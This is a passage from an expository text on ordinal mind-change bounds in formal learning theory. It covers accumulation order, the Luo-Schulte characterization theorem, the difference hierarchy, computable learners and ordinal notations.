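The ringed swans are a simplified version of a construction by Fenner, Gasarch and Postow in *The Complexity of Learning SUBSEQ(A)*. For every ordinal that a computer program can describe, they define a class of languages for which that ordinal is the smallest bound any learner can meet. When the ordinal is infinite, each language in the class has two blocks of strings, and the length of the longest string in the first block determines the bound for the second.

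### An example with patterns

Infinite bounds also occur in problems not designed to have them. A *pattern* is a string of fixed letters and variables, such as *a x b x*. Its language contains every string made by replacing each variable with a nonempty string, the same one wherever that variable occurs. Computer scientists have used unions of such languages to extract knowledge from amino acid sequences, and *The Inclusion Depth of Pattern Languages* (2026) poses an open problem about them.

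No pattern is longer than the strings it generates, so only finitely many patterns could have produced a given string, ignoring differences in variable names. Once a learner has seen one string, she can therefore set a limit on how many more times she will change her mind, which she could not do before.

Ambainis derives the bound for a learner whose target is a union of up to three pattern languages and who is eventually told, for every string, whether it belongs to the target. The learner's counter starts at ω·2. The learner gives no answer while more than one single pattern fits the evidence, and answers when only one is left. If the evidence rules out every single pattern, the learner lists the pairs that still fit. This list is finite because each pattern in a pair must account for at least one string in the evidence that the other does not. If the list has 40 pairs, the counter drops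 to ω+39, and the learner answers with the first pair, moving to another only when the evidence rules it out. If no pair survives, the learner does the same with triples. If there are 500 triples, the counter drops to 499, and no further list is needed because the target combines at most three patterns.

She therefore fixes a number at most twice, once for pairs and once for triples. The general bound is ω·n for unions of up to n+1 pattern languages. Ambainis cites Jain and Sharma's result that a learner who sees only members of the target needs ω² for unions of up to two pattern languages. Ambainis's method, which also uses negative evidence, needs only ω.

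### Procrastination

Freivalds and Smith introduced ordinal bounds under the name "procrastination", because a learner with such a bound puts off setting a limit on its mind changes. Fenner and colleagues describe a *procrastinating learner* as a machine with an extra tape that holds an ordinal. Before each mind change, the machine must replace this ordinal with a smaller one. Starting with a whole number gives an ordinary fixed bound. If the tape starts with ω or more, the machine can revise its limit as it goes, and with larger ordinals it can also limit its future revisions and revise that limit too.

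Ambainis explains that whole-number bounds were not enough because a constant bound must be the same for every target. It therefore cannot describe a machine that can state a limit after examining one member of the target. With only constant bounds, COINIT would be grouped with problems for which no such machine exists.

One problem of that kind is to identify a finite set of whole numbers from its members, when any finite set is possible and observations may repeat. The inquirer converges if she always answers with the set of numbers seen so far. But the opponent can show her 0 until she answers {0}, then 1 until she answers {0, 1}, and so on forever. Her background assumptions exclude the resulting stream, because it contains every whole number, but they don't exclude any finite part of it. A counter would therefore need a value at every stage and would have to fall infinitely often, which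 no ordinal can do, so this problem has no ordinal bound. By the same argument, the question of which colour all but finitely many swans have, which has no fixed bound, has no ordinal bound either.

Ambainis proves that a learning machine has an ordinal bound if it changes its mind only finitely often on every input, including inputs that fit none of its possible targets. To construct the counter, he arranges the points at which the machine changes its mind in a tree, with later changes below the earlier ones that lead to them. He gives each point an ordinal greater than those of all the points below it. If some point could not receive an ordinal, then some point below it could not either, and so on down the tree. Following these points would produce an input on which the machine changes its mind infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

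The ordinals had to continue past ω because some problems, such as the one with bound ω+1, need a larger bound. According to Fenner and colleagues, Freivalds and Smith showed that each increase in the ordinal lets machines learn some class they could not learn before. They used only ordinals for which a program can supply notations, since a machine has to be able to write the notations on its tape.

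### What an infinite bound is worth

Suppose a publisher prints the ornithologist's verdict in a field guide and must reprint the guide at every reversal. With a fixed bound, the publisher can set aside enough money at the start. With a bound of ω he can't, but by the first reprint he will know how many more he may have to pay for. With ω·2, the first budget may be too small, and he may have to set a second. With ω², he will know by the first reprint how many budgets he may have to set.

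If no black swan appears, he never receives a number and the counter can stay at ω forever, but then he has nothing to reprint. The number may also be very large, since a bound of ω allows a first ring numbered one million as well as one numbered 1. A method with a larger bound may still change its mind less often on a particular stream. Someone with bound ω² might reverse twice, and someone with bound ω a thousand times. The infinite ordinals rank problems by how long the final number can remain open, and indicate little about how large it will be.

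For this reason, a bound is only weak evidence that a problem is manageable. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma (1999), in *Ordinal mind change complexity of language identification*, suggest that it indicates a class's "tractability". It does separate COINIT from the problem of the finite sets, where the inquirer may never be able to limit her remaining changes. But it doesn't assure a publisher who can afford ten reprints that ten will be enough.

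A bound of ω also permits unnecessary mind changes. For example, a hasty learner on COINIT might answer L₀, the set of all whole numbers, whenever she sees a new smallest number. If the next number is not smaller, she switches to Lₘ, where m is the smallest number so far. She converges, and L₀ never conflicts with her evidence. The table compares her with Luo and Schulte's learner on a stream that begins 5, 7, 4, 9, 0.

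| Number shown | Luo and Schulte's learner | Her counter | Hasty learner | Her counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | ? | ω | ? | ω |
| 5 | L₅ | 5 | L₀ | 10 |
| 7 | L₅ | 5 | L₅ | 9 |
| 4 | L₄ | 4 | L₀ | 8 |
| 9 | L₄ | 4 | L₄ | 7 |
| 0 | L₀ | 0 | L₀ | 0 |

The hasty learner changes her mind four times on this stream, and Luo and Schulte's learner does so twice. If the first number is 5, the hasty learner may change her mind as many as ten times, although five changes are enough. She makes all ten changes if the numbers fall one at a time, with a repetition after each.

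Both learners still have bound ω, the best possible for COINIT as a whole. A third learner could change its verdict a million times for every new smallest number and have the same bound, because the first number would put a finite limit on the total. Luo and Schulte rule out such unnecessary changes by requiring a learner to attain the best bound anew as evidence comes in. After a first number of 5, the best bound is 5, and the hasty learner does not attain it.

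## How the structure of a problem fixes its bound

So far, we have found bounds by inventing an opponent who forces mind changes and a method that never makes more than the opponent can force. We can often skip both steps, because the least bound depends only on which hypotheses finite evidence can single out, and in what order. We calculate it with a procedure that Georg Cantor introduced in 1883 for sets of points. He removed every isolated point, then every point that had become isolated as a result, and so on. The more rounds of removal a hypothesis survives, the more mind changes an inquirer may have to make after answering with it.

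### Isolated hypotheses and accumulation order

Suppose, as in COINIT, that each hypothesis is a set, and that the inquirer sees the members of the true one in any order, possibly with repetitions and pauses. A hypothesis is *isolated* in a class if some finite selection of its members fits no other hypothesis in the class. Once the inquirer has seen those members, she knows which hypothesis is true. A hypothesis that is not isolated is an *accumulation point* of the class. However many of its members she has seen, some other hypothesis in the class also fits them.

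The only isolated hypothesis in COINIT is L₀, because no other set contains 0. L₅ is an accumulation point, because every finite subset of L₅ is also a subset of L₄. Once we remove L₀, L₁ becomes isolated, since only L₀ and L₁ contain 1. Removing L₁ then isolates L₂, and so on.

Let C be a class of hypotheses and C(α) what remains of it after α rounds of removal. The definition has three parts:

- C(0) is the whole class;
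- C(α+1) contains the accumulation points of C(α);
- if λ is a limit ordinal, meaning one such as ω that has no immediate predecessor, C(λ) contains the hypotheses that belong to C(β) for every β below λ.

The *accumulation order* of a hypothesis is the largest α for which it belongs to C(α). The accumulation order of the class is the smallest ordinal at least as large as the order of every hypothesis in it. In COINIT, Lᵢ has order i, so the class has order ω, although none of its members does.

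Adding the empty set to COINIT gives a hypothesis of order ω, and allows for the possibility that no number ever appears. The evidence for this hypothesis is an endless pause, and every other hypothesis fits any finite part of it. The empty set therefore survives every finite round. After all of them, it is the only hypothesis left, so it is isolated and the next round removes it.

Luo and Schulte illustrate Cantor's procedure with points in the plane, where a point is isolated if some disc around it contains no other point of the set. Take all points (1/n, 1/m), where n and m are positive whole numbers, together with the points (1/n, 0) and (0, 1/m) on the axes and the origin. The first round removes the isolated points, which are those not on an axis. The remaining points other than the origin are then isolated, so the second round removes them. The third round removes the origin, the only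 point left. In a learning problem, a finite body of evidence takes the place of the disc.

### Linear subspaces

A linear subspace of three-dimensional rational space is a set of vectors with rational coordinates that contains the sums and rational multiples of its members. The four kinds are the zero vector by itself, the lines through the origin, the planes through the origin, and the whole space. The inquirer knows that her target is one of these subspaces and sees its vectors one at a time.

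Only the whole space is isolated at first, so the first round removes it alone. Three vectors that do not lie in one plane identify it, whereas any vectors from a plane also belong to the whole space. Once the whole space is removed, two vectors that do not lie on one line identify a plane, so the second round removes all the planes. A single nonzero vector then identifies a line, so the third round removes the lines, and the fourth removes the zero subspace. The orders are therefore 0 for the whole space, 1 for a plane, 2 for a line and 3 for the zero subspace, and the class has order 3.

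Luo and Schulte's method for this problem outputs the smallest subspace that contains every vector seen so far. The table shows the method applied to four observations.

| Vector shown | Answer | Accumulation order of the answer | Mind changes so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | zero subspace | 3 | 0 |
| (1,0,0) | the line along the first axis | 2 | 1 |
| (2,0,0) | the same line | 2 | 1 |
| (0,1,0) | the plane of the first two axes | 1 | 2 |
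| (0,0,1) | the whole space | 0 | 3 |

The vector (2,0,0) doesn't change her answer because it lies on the line she has named. Each of the other three lies outside her current answer and forces her to name a larger subspace. No convergent method can guarantee fewer than three changes. An opponent can repeat the zero vector until she names the zero subspace, then show vectors from one line until she names that line, and then do the same with a plane containing the line and finally with the whole space. The same argument gives a bound of n in n dimensions.

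The problem has an application in particle physics. We can write a reaction as a vector that records the net change in the number of each kind of particle. The reactions that a set of conservation principles permits then form a linear subspace. The smallest subspace containing the observed reactions corresponds to the strictest principles that fit them. Luo and Schulte report that the theories physicists accept appear to match this method's answers. This match in results doesn't establish that physicists were trying to avoid mind changes.

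In both COINIT and the subspace problem, we can also find a hypothesis's order by counting the successively larger hypotheses that contain it. A line lies inside a plane, which lies inside the whole space, so its order is 2. L₃ lies inside L₂, L₁ and L₀, so its order is 3. A smaller hypothesis has a higher order than a larger one that contains it, because all the evidence for the smaller also fits the larger. Luo (2007) proves in *Mind Change Optimal Learning* that a hypothesis's order equals the length of the longest chain of successively larger hypotheses above it whenever each possible observation belongs to only finitely many hypotheses. COINIT meets this condition; the number 5, for example, belongs to only six of its sets. The subspace problem doesn't, since infinitely many planes contain a given vector, but the count happens to give the right order there too.

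Counting the length of chains can also give the wrong bound. Suppose the target is either the set of all even numbers or, for some n, the set of even numbers up to 2n together with the odd number 2n+1. No hypothesis in this class contains another, so every chain has length 0. But the set of all even numbers is an accumulation point of order 1, because any finite selection of even numbers also fits the other sets once n is large enough. An inquirer who has answered "all even numbers" may therefore have to change her mind when an odd number appears.

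### The characterization theorem

Luo and Schulte prove that some method identifies a class with mind-change bound α exactly when the accumulation order of the class is at most α. Their methods may withhold a verdict and need not be computable.

For the first half of the proof, suppose the order of the class is at most α. We need a method with that bound, and a slightly simplified version of theirs works. At each stage, if one of the hypotheses that fit the evidence has a higher order than all the others, the inquirer answers with it. Otherwise she repeats her previous answer, or withholds if she hasn't given one.

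To see that she converges, let H be the true hypothesis and β its order. H remained after β rounds and was removed in the next, so it was isolated in C(β). Some finite set of its members therefore fits no other hypothesis in C(β), which contains exactly the hypotheses of order β or more. Once she has seen every member of that set, any other hypothesis that still fits has an order below β, so she answers H. All later observations are members of H, so they cannot rule it out, and she keeps that answer.

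Her counter is the order of her current answer, or α while she withholds. Suppose she changes her mind from H to H′. When she first adopted H, it had a higher order than every rival that fit the evidence. H′ was one of those rivals, since it fits the larger body of evidence she has now. H′ therefore has a lower order than H, so her counter falls.

This method sometimes keeps an answer that the evidence has refuted, and in some problems it has to. Suppose the inquirer will see either nothing or a star together with the members of one set in COINIT. "Nothing" has order ω, so she starts with that answer. If the star comes first, it refutes her answer, but no remaining hypothesis has the highest order yet. Going back to ? would count as a mind change, and her counter would have to fall from ω to some whole number k. The first number to appear could then be larger than k, and the opponent could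 force more than k further changes. If instead she keeps the refuted answer until a number m arrives, her counter falls from ω straight to m.

For the other half of the proof, suppose a convergent method has a counter that starts at α. We show by induction on β that whenever a hypothesis that survives β rounds fits the evidence, the counter is at least β. Since every hypothesis fits before the first observation, no hypothesis has an order above α. The case β = 0 is trivial. For β > 0, assume the statement holds for every smaller ordinal. Let H be a hypothesis that survives β rounds and fits the evidence, and take any γ < β.

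1. An opponent shows the inquirer members of H until she answers H, as she eventually must if her method converges.
2. She has now seen a finite selection of members of H. Since H survives round γ+1, it is an accumulation point of C(γ), so some other hypothesis H′ in C(γ) fits the same selection.
3. The opponent shows her members of H′ until she answers H′. On the way she has to give up H, which is a mind change.
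4. At that change the evidence fits H′, which survives γ rounds, so by assumption the counter is still at least γ. It has just fallen, so it was greater than γ before.

The counter was therefore greater than every γ below β, which makes it at least β.

The same argument shows that a class has no mind-change bound if some of its hypotheses survive every round of removal, because the counter would have to be at least as large as every ordinal, and no ordinal is that large. A class therefore has a mind-change bound exactly when the rounds eventually remove all of its hypotheses. Mathematicians call such a class *scattered*.

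We can also apply the theorem after seeing some evidence, by ignoring the hypotheses that the evidence rules out. If the first number in COINIT is 5, only L₀ to L₅ remain, and the highest order among them is 5. This is the limit we found earlier with an opponent.

Luo and Schulte credit the idea to Apsitis, who in 1994 applied Cantor's procedure to learning functions, where the learner sees the values of an unknown function one after another and has to identify it. Apsitis showed that no learner can meet a bound below the accumulation order of the class of functions. This result corresponds to the second half of the proof above. He used it to construct, for each ordinal that a program can describe, a class of functions that learners can identify only with a bound larger than that ordinal. Luo and Schulte extended the approach to sets and added the other half of the proof, which supplies a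 method.

### Removing finite histories

An inquirer can answer a yes-or-no question without singling out one hypothesis or one stream. The ornithologist knows the answer once she has seen a nonblack raven, even though infinitely many streams are still possible. To find the bound in such cases, we remove finite histories of observations once they leave only one answer open.

Alexander gives the procedure for the case in which every infinite sequence of observations is possible. We start with all finite histories, including the empty one. An infinite sequence survives as long as all its finite initial parts do. In each round we remove every history whose surviving infinite continuations all give the same answer, and every history that has none. At a limit ordinal we keep the histories that have survived every earlier round.

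For the claim that exactly two swans are black, the procedure takes three rounds.

| Round | Histories removed | Answer on their surviving continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | three or more black swans | no |
| 2 | two black swans | yes |
| 3 | one black swan or none | no |

The first round keeps histories with two black swans, because a third could still appear. But it removes every history with three, and with them every stream on which a third black swan appears. In the second round, a history with two black swans can therefore continue only with white swans, and the claim is true on that stream. By the third round no surviving stream has more than one black swan, so the claim is false on all of them. The last column, read from bottom to top, gives the sequence of verdicts that an opponent can force, which is no, yes, no.

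A history is never removed later than a shorter history that it continues, because every continuation of the longer one also continues the shorter one. The empty history is therefore always among the last to be removed. Alexander's theorem implies that the least bound on reversals is the number of rounds the empty history survives, which is two in this example.

His proof also supplies a method. Each history disappears in some round. If any of its continuations still survive at that point, they all have the same answer, and the method gives it. If none do, the method repeats its previous verdict, or answers no if it has not yet given one. The counter is the number of rounds the current history survives. No method can do better, because after a history that survives γ+1 rounds, the opponent can follow a surviving stream on which the current verdict is wrong, and when the inquirer reverses,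 the new history still survives γ rounds.

Alexander's inquirer must say yes or no before the first observation, so his bound can be one higher than for an inquirer who may withhold judgment. For the claim that the first raven is black if and only if all the later ones are, the empty history survives two rounds, so Alexander's inquirer may need two reversals. An inquirer who may wait to see the first raven needs at most one.

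A question much like COINIT has an infinite bound. The inquirer sees an arbitrary infinite sequence of whole numbers and wants to know whether its smallest number is odd. The first round removes the histories that contain a 0, since nothing smaller can follow. The second removes those whose smallest number is 1, because none of their surviving continuations contains a 0. In general, a history whose smallest number is m survives m rounds. After all the finite rounds, only the empty history is left. The next round removes it, because every infinite sequence that continues it has a first number and so was eliminated at a finite round. The empty history has therefore survived ω rounds, so the least bound is ω.

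The idea comes from William Wadge's 1983 dissertation. Wadge removes streams, whereas Alexander removes finite histories. In each round, Wadge keeps a stream if every finite part of it fits both a surviving stream on which the claim is true and one on which the claim is false. Alexander proves that both procedures leave the same streams at every stage.

### The infinite levels of the difference hierarchy

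At a finite level of the difference hierarchy, we build a claim from a finite list of nested verifiable claims. The infinite levels allow an infinite list, provided that it is well ordered. For level θ, we take a verifiable claim A_η for each ordinal η below θ, such that each claim entails all the later ones. The resulting claim is true when at least one A_η is true and the index η of the first true one has the opposite parity to θ. Every ordinal is a whole number added to 0 or to a limit ordinal, and it has the same parity as that whole number, so ω is even and ω+1 is odd.

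At the finite levels this gives the same claims as before, but with the list in reverse order. For "exactly two swans are black", A₀ is "at least three swans are black" and A₁ is "at least two swans are black". Level 2 is even, so the claim is true when the first true A is at position 1, which happens when at least two swans are black but fewer than three are.

The claim that the smallest number in a sequence is odd belongs to level ω. Let A_k be the claim that some number no larger than k appears in the sequence. The first true A_k is the one where k is the smallest number. Since ω is even, the level-ω claim built from the A_k is true when that k is odd.

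The inquirer finds the first claim on the list that her evidence entails and answers according to its position. She answers no while the evidence entails none. More evidence can move her to an earlier position but never to a later one, so the position serves as her counter. In the swan example with bound ω+1, the first black swan proves a claim at position ω, and the ring on the second moves her to a finite position. Alexander proves that a yes-or-no question has bound α, for any α above 0, exactly when the claim or its negation belongs to level α.

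A theorem of Felix Hausdorff and Kazimierz Kuratowski, which Alexander cites from a textbook by Alexander Kechris, then guarantees a bound. It implies that when every infinite sequence is possible, any yes-or-no question that some method decides in the limit belongs to a countable level of the hierarchy. An ordinal is countable if we can match each ordinal below it with a different whole number.

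The removal procedure explains both parts of this result. There are only countably many finite histories of whole-number observations, and each round removes at least one until removal stops, so it stops after countably many rounds. Suppose some histories are left. Each has one continuation on which the claim is true and another on which it is false, and all the finite parts of both continuations are also left. An opponent can follow whichever continuation makes the current verdict wrong until the inquirer reverses, then switch to a continuation of the other kind, and so on forever. The resulting stream keeps her method from ever settling, so the method does not decide the question in the limit. Therefore, if a method does decide it, removal leaves no histories.

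### Problems with no bound

The class of all finite sets of whole numbers has no bound, as we saw when an opponent kept adding new numbers. Cantor's procedure gives the same answer without an opponent. If we add a new number to any finite set, we get another finite set that contains every selection of the first set's members. No hypothesis is therefore isolated, and the first round removes nothing. Every later round starts from the same class, so it removes nothing either. Luo and Schulte credit Ambainis and colleagues with the result that this class has no bound.

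Removal can also start and then stop before every set is gone. Suppose the target is either a finite set of even numbers or a set whose only member is an odd number. The first round removes sets such as {1} and {3}, each of which a single observation identifies. The finite sets of even numbers are never removed, so the class has no bound. If the first number the inquirer sees is 3, however, she knows the answer and needs no mind changes after that. A problem without a bound at the start may therefore have one after some of the possible evidence, but that evidence is not guaranteed to arrive.

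An inquirer who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black can decide in the limit which is true by always answering with the colour of the last swan she saw. However, there is no bound on how many times she may have to change her answer.

Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets (2016), in *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems*, give a general test that confirms this. They prove that, under any background assumptions, a claim is decidable in the limit exactly when both it and its negation are countable unions of claims that each conjoin a verifiable claim and a refutable one. "All but finitely many swans are white" means that for some n, every swan after the n-th is white. For each n this is refutable, and it counts as such a conjunction because we can pair it with a trivially verifiable claim. Given what the inquirer knows, the negation is "all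 but finitely many swans are black", which has the same form, so the original claim passes the test.

The removal procedure here counts only the streams that her background assumptions allow. After any finite history of white and black swans, the claim is true if every later swan is white and false if every later swan is black. Her assumptions allow both continuations, so the first round removes no histories, and later rounds can't remove any either.

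Alexander's theorem doesn't cover restricted background assumptions, but the earlier argument against a counter does. After any history, the opponent can force another reversal, so a counter would have to decrease forever, which is impossible.

Her question is decidable in the limit but has no ordinal bound. This does not contradict Hausdorff and Kuratowski's theorem, which applies when every stream is possible. If every stream were possible, an opponent could keep switching colours forever, and no method could decide her question.

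The inquirer's background assumptions preserve convergence by excluding the resulting stream, but they exclude none of its finite parts and so do not limit her reversals. The proof of the theorem reached a contradiction because the leftover histories led to a stream on which the method failed. Here they lead to a stream outside her assumptions, so no contradiction follows.

The theorem still holds if the background assumptions are refutable, meaning that every stream they exclude has a finite part that rules it out. The assumptions allow every finite part of the opponent's stream, so they allow the whole stream, and a convergent method must eventually settle on a verdict for it.

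Refutability is sufficient for an ordinal bound but not necessary. Suppose the inquirer knows only that infinitely many swans are black. No finite run of white swans refutes this, yet any yes-or-no question that a method can decide in the limit under this assumption has an ordinal bound. If one had no bound, the opponent could keep switching streams and force the inquirer to reverse forever. Each stream he follows contains infinitely many black swans, so before each switch he can wait for one more black swan as well as for her reversal. The resulting stream then satisfies the assumption, and her method fails on it. Waiting does not help him in the earlier example, because any stream on which he switches forever has infinitely many swans of each colour.

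A stronger assumption can make it possible to answer the colour question without any change of mind. If the inquirer knows that at most 100 swans have the less common colour, she can withhold judgment until she has seen 101 swans of one colour, which happens by the 201st swan at the latest. She then knows the answer.

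## Bounds for computable learners

The accumulation order gives the least bound when methods need not be computable, as in Luo and Schulte's theorem. A computable learner may need more mind changes, and it must also compute the counter that limits them.

Suppose an inquirer receives the full text of a computer program and wants to know whether it ever halts. The text determines the answer, so a method that need not be computable can answer correctly at once and never change its answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every text. But a program can start by answering no, then run the given program step by step and switch to yes if it halts. A computable method may therefore need to change its answer once, even though it receives no new evidence.

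*Calculating the Mind Change Complexity of Learning Algebraic Structures* examines the same effect in algebra, where the number of mind changes needed to learn a family of structures can depend on the learner's computing power.

### Answers that a program can approximate

A set of whole numbers is *n-c.e.* (n-computably enumerable) if some program eventually settles on the right answer to every question "is x in the set?", each time starting from "no" and changing its answer at most n times. The 1-c.e. sets are the computably enumerable ones, whose members a program can list. If we number all programs, the numbers of those that halt form such a set.

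The programs that halt on input 0 but not on input 1 form a 2-c.e. set. We start with no and run the program on both inputs. We switch to yes if it halts on 0 while still running on 1, and switch back if it then halts on 1. One change is not enough. Given any program p, we can write another that halts immediately on 0 and runs p on 1. The new program is in the set exactly when p never halts, so a method that started with no and changed at most once could confirm that p never halts. Since we can confirm that p halts by running it, we could then decide whether any given program halts, which no computable method can do.

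These sets form a computable version of the difference hierarchy, with computably enumerable sets in place of verifiable claims. Putnam's "k-trial predicates" are almost the same, except that he lets the program choose its first answer. Every n-c.e. set is therefore n-trial, and every k-trial predicate is (k+1)-c.e. because a program can always say no first. Putnam proved that a predicate is k-trial for some k exactly when we can build it from finitely many computably enumerable ones with "and", "or" and "not".

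Each increase in n adds new sets. To prove this, we list all programs that could answer membership questions and modify each one so that it starts with no, repeats its last answer while it is still computing, and keeps its answer fixed after n changes. Every n-c.e. set then has a program on the list. Let D contain x exactly when the x-th program's final answer about x is no. A program can approximate D by first answering no and then always giving the opposite of the x-th program's current answer, which takes at most n+1 changes. D is therefore (n+1)-c.e., but it is not n-c.e., because for every x it differs from the x-th program's set at x.

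Logicians have extended such counts to ordinals to compare how much a program could compute with access to different computably enumerable sets. Ko (2019), in *Nonlowness independent from frequent mind changes*, compares this measure with lowness. A set is "low" if giving programs access to it makes their halting problem no harder. Ko proves that both low and nonlow sets occur at every "reasonable" ordinal level, so a set's level doesn't determine whether it is low.

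### The Case-Smith separation

In Case and Smith's setting, a learner receives the values f(0), f(1), f(2), … of an unknown computable function f and outputs programs. It succeeds if it eventually settles on a program that computes f. Moving from one program to another counts as a mind change even if both compute the same function.

Case and Smith proved in 1983 that for every n there is a class of functions that a program can learn with n+1 mind changes but not with n. One such class consists of the functions that are nonzero at no more than n+1 places. The learner outputs a program that reproduces the nonzero values seen so far and gives 0 everywhere else. It changes its answer only when a new nonzero value appears, so n+1 changes are enough.

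An opponent can force all n+1 changes much as he did with black swans. He shows zeros and adds a 1 each time the learner's current program would be correct if only zeros followed. This argument doesn't require the learner to be computable, so n changes are too few for an unrestricted learner as well.

Case and Smith's theorem is stronger than this example, because it says that the n+1 changes can still be necessary even if the final program may be wrong at any finite number of places. The class above doesn't show this, because "always 0" is wrong at only finitely many places for every function in it. The class of functions that never decrease and never exceed n+1 does show it. The opponent shows zeros until the learner's program gives 0 at all but finitely many places, then ones until it gives 1 at all but finitely many places, and so on up to n+1.

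In on-line learning, a learner predicts whether each item belongs to the target before finding out, and we can count its wrong predictions instead of mind changes. Jain and Sharma, in *On a Generalized Notion of Mistake Bounds*, prove that the classes learnable with an ordinal bound on such mistakes are exactly those learnable with the same bound on mind changes. The result assumes that the mind-changing learner sees both positive and negative examples, and that its answers always fit the evidence and are programs that halt on every input. A mind-change bound then gives the same mistake bound because the learner can use its current program to predict the next item, and every wrong prediction forces it to change that program.

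### Notations for ordinals

Freivalds and Smith extended the separation to infinite ordinals. A program can only store finite strings of symbols, so it needs a *notation* for each ordinal its counter may take. It must also be able to move from each notation to notations for smaller ordinals.

Ambainis defines a system of notations by what programs can do with it:

- given a notation, a program can tell whether it denotes 0, an ordinal with an immediate predecessor, or a limit ordinal;
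- if there is an immediate predecessor, a program can find a notation for it;
- for a limit ordinal, a program can list notations for an increasing sequence of ordinals that converges to it.

An ordinal is *constructive* if some system has a notation for it. There are only countably many programs, so the constructive ordinals stop at a countable ordinal, which has no notation in any system.

A learner can lower its counter by moving from a notation to its predecessor, or from a limit ordinal to any term in its sequence. It can repeat these steps, but it cannot jump to a notation just because that notation denotes a smaller ordinal. This restriction is necessary because no program can compare arbitrary notations in every system.

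Expressions such as ω·3 + 17 form one notation system for ordinals. With addition, multiplication and exponentiation, they cover every ordinal below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on.

The logician Stephen Kleene devised a universal system in which the notations are whole numbers. The number 1 denotes the ordinal 0. If x denotes an ordinal, 2^x denotes the next one, so 2, 4 and 16 denote the ordinals 1, 2 and 3. If program number y lists notations for an increasing sequence of ordinals, 3·5^y denotes the sequence's limit. Many programs list the notations 1, 2, 4, 16, …, so ω has many notations.

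### When the notation affects what a program can learn

Ambainis found that the choice of system makes no difference for bounds below ω², but does at ω². He constructed two systems such that, with a counter starting at ω², programs using either one can learn some class that programs using the other cannot.

A problem he uses in a related proof shows how this can happen. A learner receives the values of a function f, and at most h(f(0)) of the values after the first are nonzero, where h is a fixed function. The learner can again reproduce the values so far and predict zeros for the rest. An unrestricted learner sets its counter to h(f(0)) after the first value, which gives a bound of ω. A program can output the same answers, but it can compute that counter only if h is computable.

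Ambainis uses functions h that no program can compute, although a program can approximate each value by guesses that eventually stop changing. For any system with at most one notation per ordinal, and any ordinal α that it covers, he constructs an h for which no program can learn the class if its counter starts at that system's notation for α.

He builds h by running every such learner. To defeat the i-th one, he proceeds as follows:

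1. He shows it a function that starts with i and continues with zeros, until it outputs a program.
2. He considers two ways to continue the values it has read. One has only zeros, and the other has a 1 followed by zeros. The learner's current program is wrong for at least one of them.
3. If the learner changes its program on one of these functions, he keeps that function, splits it again after the values read so far, and raises his guess for h(i) by one.

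The learner's counter can fall only finitely often, so the splitting stops. The learner then either settles on the same program for the two remaining functions or never outputs a program. Either way, it fails on a function in the class, because h(i) is large enough for the class to include the functions used. A larger α doesn't help, because its counter can't fall forever either.

He then builds another system around h, in which ω² is enough. For each i, it contains a notation for ω·(h(i)+1), which is h(i)+1 copies of ω laid end to end. At its first mind change, the learner replaces ω² with the notation for i = f(0). At later changes it moves down from one copy of ω to the next, without needing to know how many there are, by searching the sequence of notations until the guesses for h(i) have risen far enough to supply another copy.

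No system could hide h(i) in a notation for a finite ordinal, because a program could compute h(i) by counting predecessors down to 0. A starting value below ω² limits the number of copies of ω to a constant, which we can write into the learner's program. The notation can supply a number of copies that the program cannot compute only if the starting value is ω² or greater.

Ambainis proves that Kleene's system is the strongest, because a program can translate notations from any other system into it. The everyday expressions are the weakest for bounds below ω²+ω·2, because anything a program can learn with them, it can learn with the same ordinal in any other system. The bound of ω² for learning unions of two pattern languages from positive examples therefore holds in every system. At ω²+ω·2 the everyday expressions are no longer the weakest, because they allow a program to learn something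 that it cannot learn with the same ordinal in some other system.

The problem with h shows that a larger ordinal cannot make up for a weaker system of notations. A better system cannot replace a larger ordinal either, because for any system and any ordinal α it covers, some class is learnable with bound α in that system but with no smaller ordinal in any system. For a program, a bound of ω² or more may therefore be incomplete unless the system is also given. Fenner and colleagues deal with this by fixing one notation for each constructive ordinal. They expect the classes they define to depend on the choice, but their theorems hold for every such choice.

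A counter can also take its values from an ordered set that, unlike the ordinals, has infinite descending sequences, as long as no program can list one. If a learner changed its mind forever on a computable function, a program could list such a sequence by running the learner on that function. The counter therefore still guarantees finitely many changes on every computable function, though not on uncomputable functions. Ambainis, Freivalds and Smith (1999) allowed procrastinating learners to use counters from arbitrary linearly ordered sets, and found that certain sets give new types of learning. Sharma, Stephan and Ventsov also generalized the ordinal measure in *Generalized Notions of Mind Change Complexity* (1997).

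### Learning from positive examples

A program that changes its mind only finitely often on every input has an ordinal bound, but it may be hard to tell whether a problem has such a learner. Ambainis, Jain and Sharma give conditions that guarantee that one exists when the learner receives only members of the target language. They consider *indexed families*, which are lists of languages L₀, L₁, L₂, … for which a single program can decide, given i and x, whether x belongs to Lᵢ.

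A family of languages lacks *finite elasticity* if there is an infinite sequence of observations x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that, for every k, some language in the family contains all the observations before x_k but not x_k itself. The family of all finite sets of whole numbers lacks it, because {0, 1, …, k−1} contains every number before k but not k. If a family has finite elasticity, and a program can learn it while changing its answer only when the evidence contradicts that answer, then some program learns it with an ordinal bound on its mind changes.

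The proof uses a modified learner that adopts a new answer only if that answer fits everything the learner had seen when it last changed its answer. If this learner kept changing its answer forever, the evidence against its successive answers would produce a sequence that finite elasticity rules out.

An indexed family has an ordinal bound on mind changes if each observation belongs to only finitely many of its languages. But for every constructive ordinal α, there is a family of this kind that no program can learn with bound α.

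Each language in the construction is a set of pairs (i,0), (i,1), …, (i,s). For each i, the construction adds longer sets as long as the i-th learner with bound α can be made to change its mind. This produces only finitely many sets, and the learner fails on at least one of them. The accumulation order of the whole family is at most ω, because the first pair reveals i and leaves finitely many sets. A program can learn the family as an unrestricted inquirer would, by naming the smallest set that contains the evidence, and it needs a larger bound only because it cannot compute how many sets there are for each i.

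### Learning automata for subsequences

A *subsequence* of a string is what remains after deleting zero or more of its letters. Fenner and colleagues derive from Graham Higman's work that, for any language, some finite automaton accepts exactly the subsequences of the language's strings. They study learners that find out, one string at a time, whether each string belongs to the language, and must settle on that automaton.

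No program can do this for every language decidable in polynomial time. For any given learner, the proof constructs a language of strings of 0s on which the learner fails. To decide whether a string belongs to this language, a program runs the learner for a limited time on the shorter strings. It excludes the string if the learner's latest automaton accepts every string of 0s, and includes it otherwise. If the learner settled on an automaton that accepts every string of 0s, the language would be finite and the answer wrong. If it settled on any other automaton, the language would be infinite, so every string of 0s would be a subsequence of one of its strings, and the answer would again be wrong. A learner that could look up which programs halt could succeed on every computably enumerable language, including all those decidable in polynomial time.

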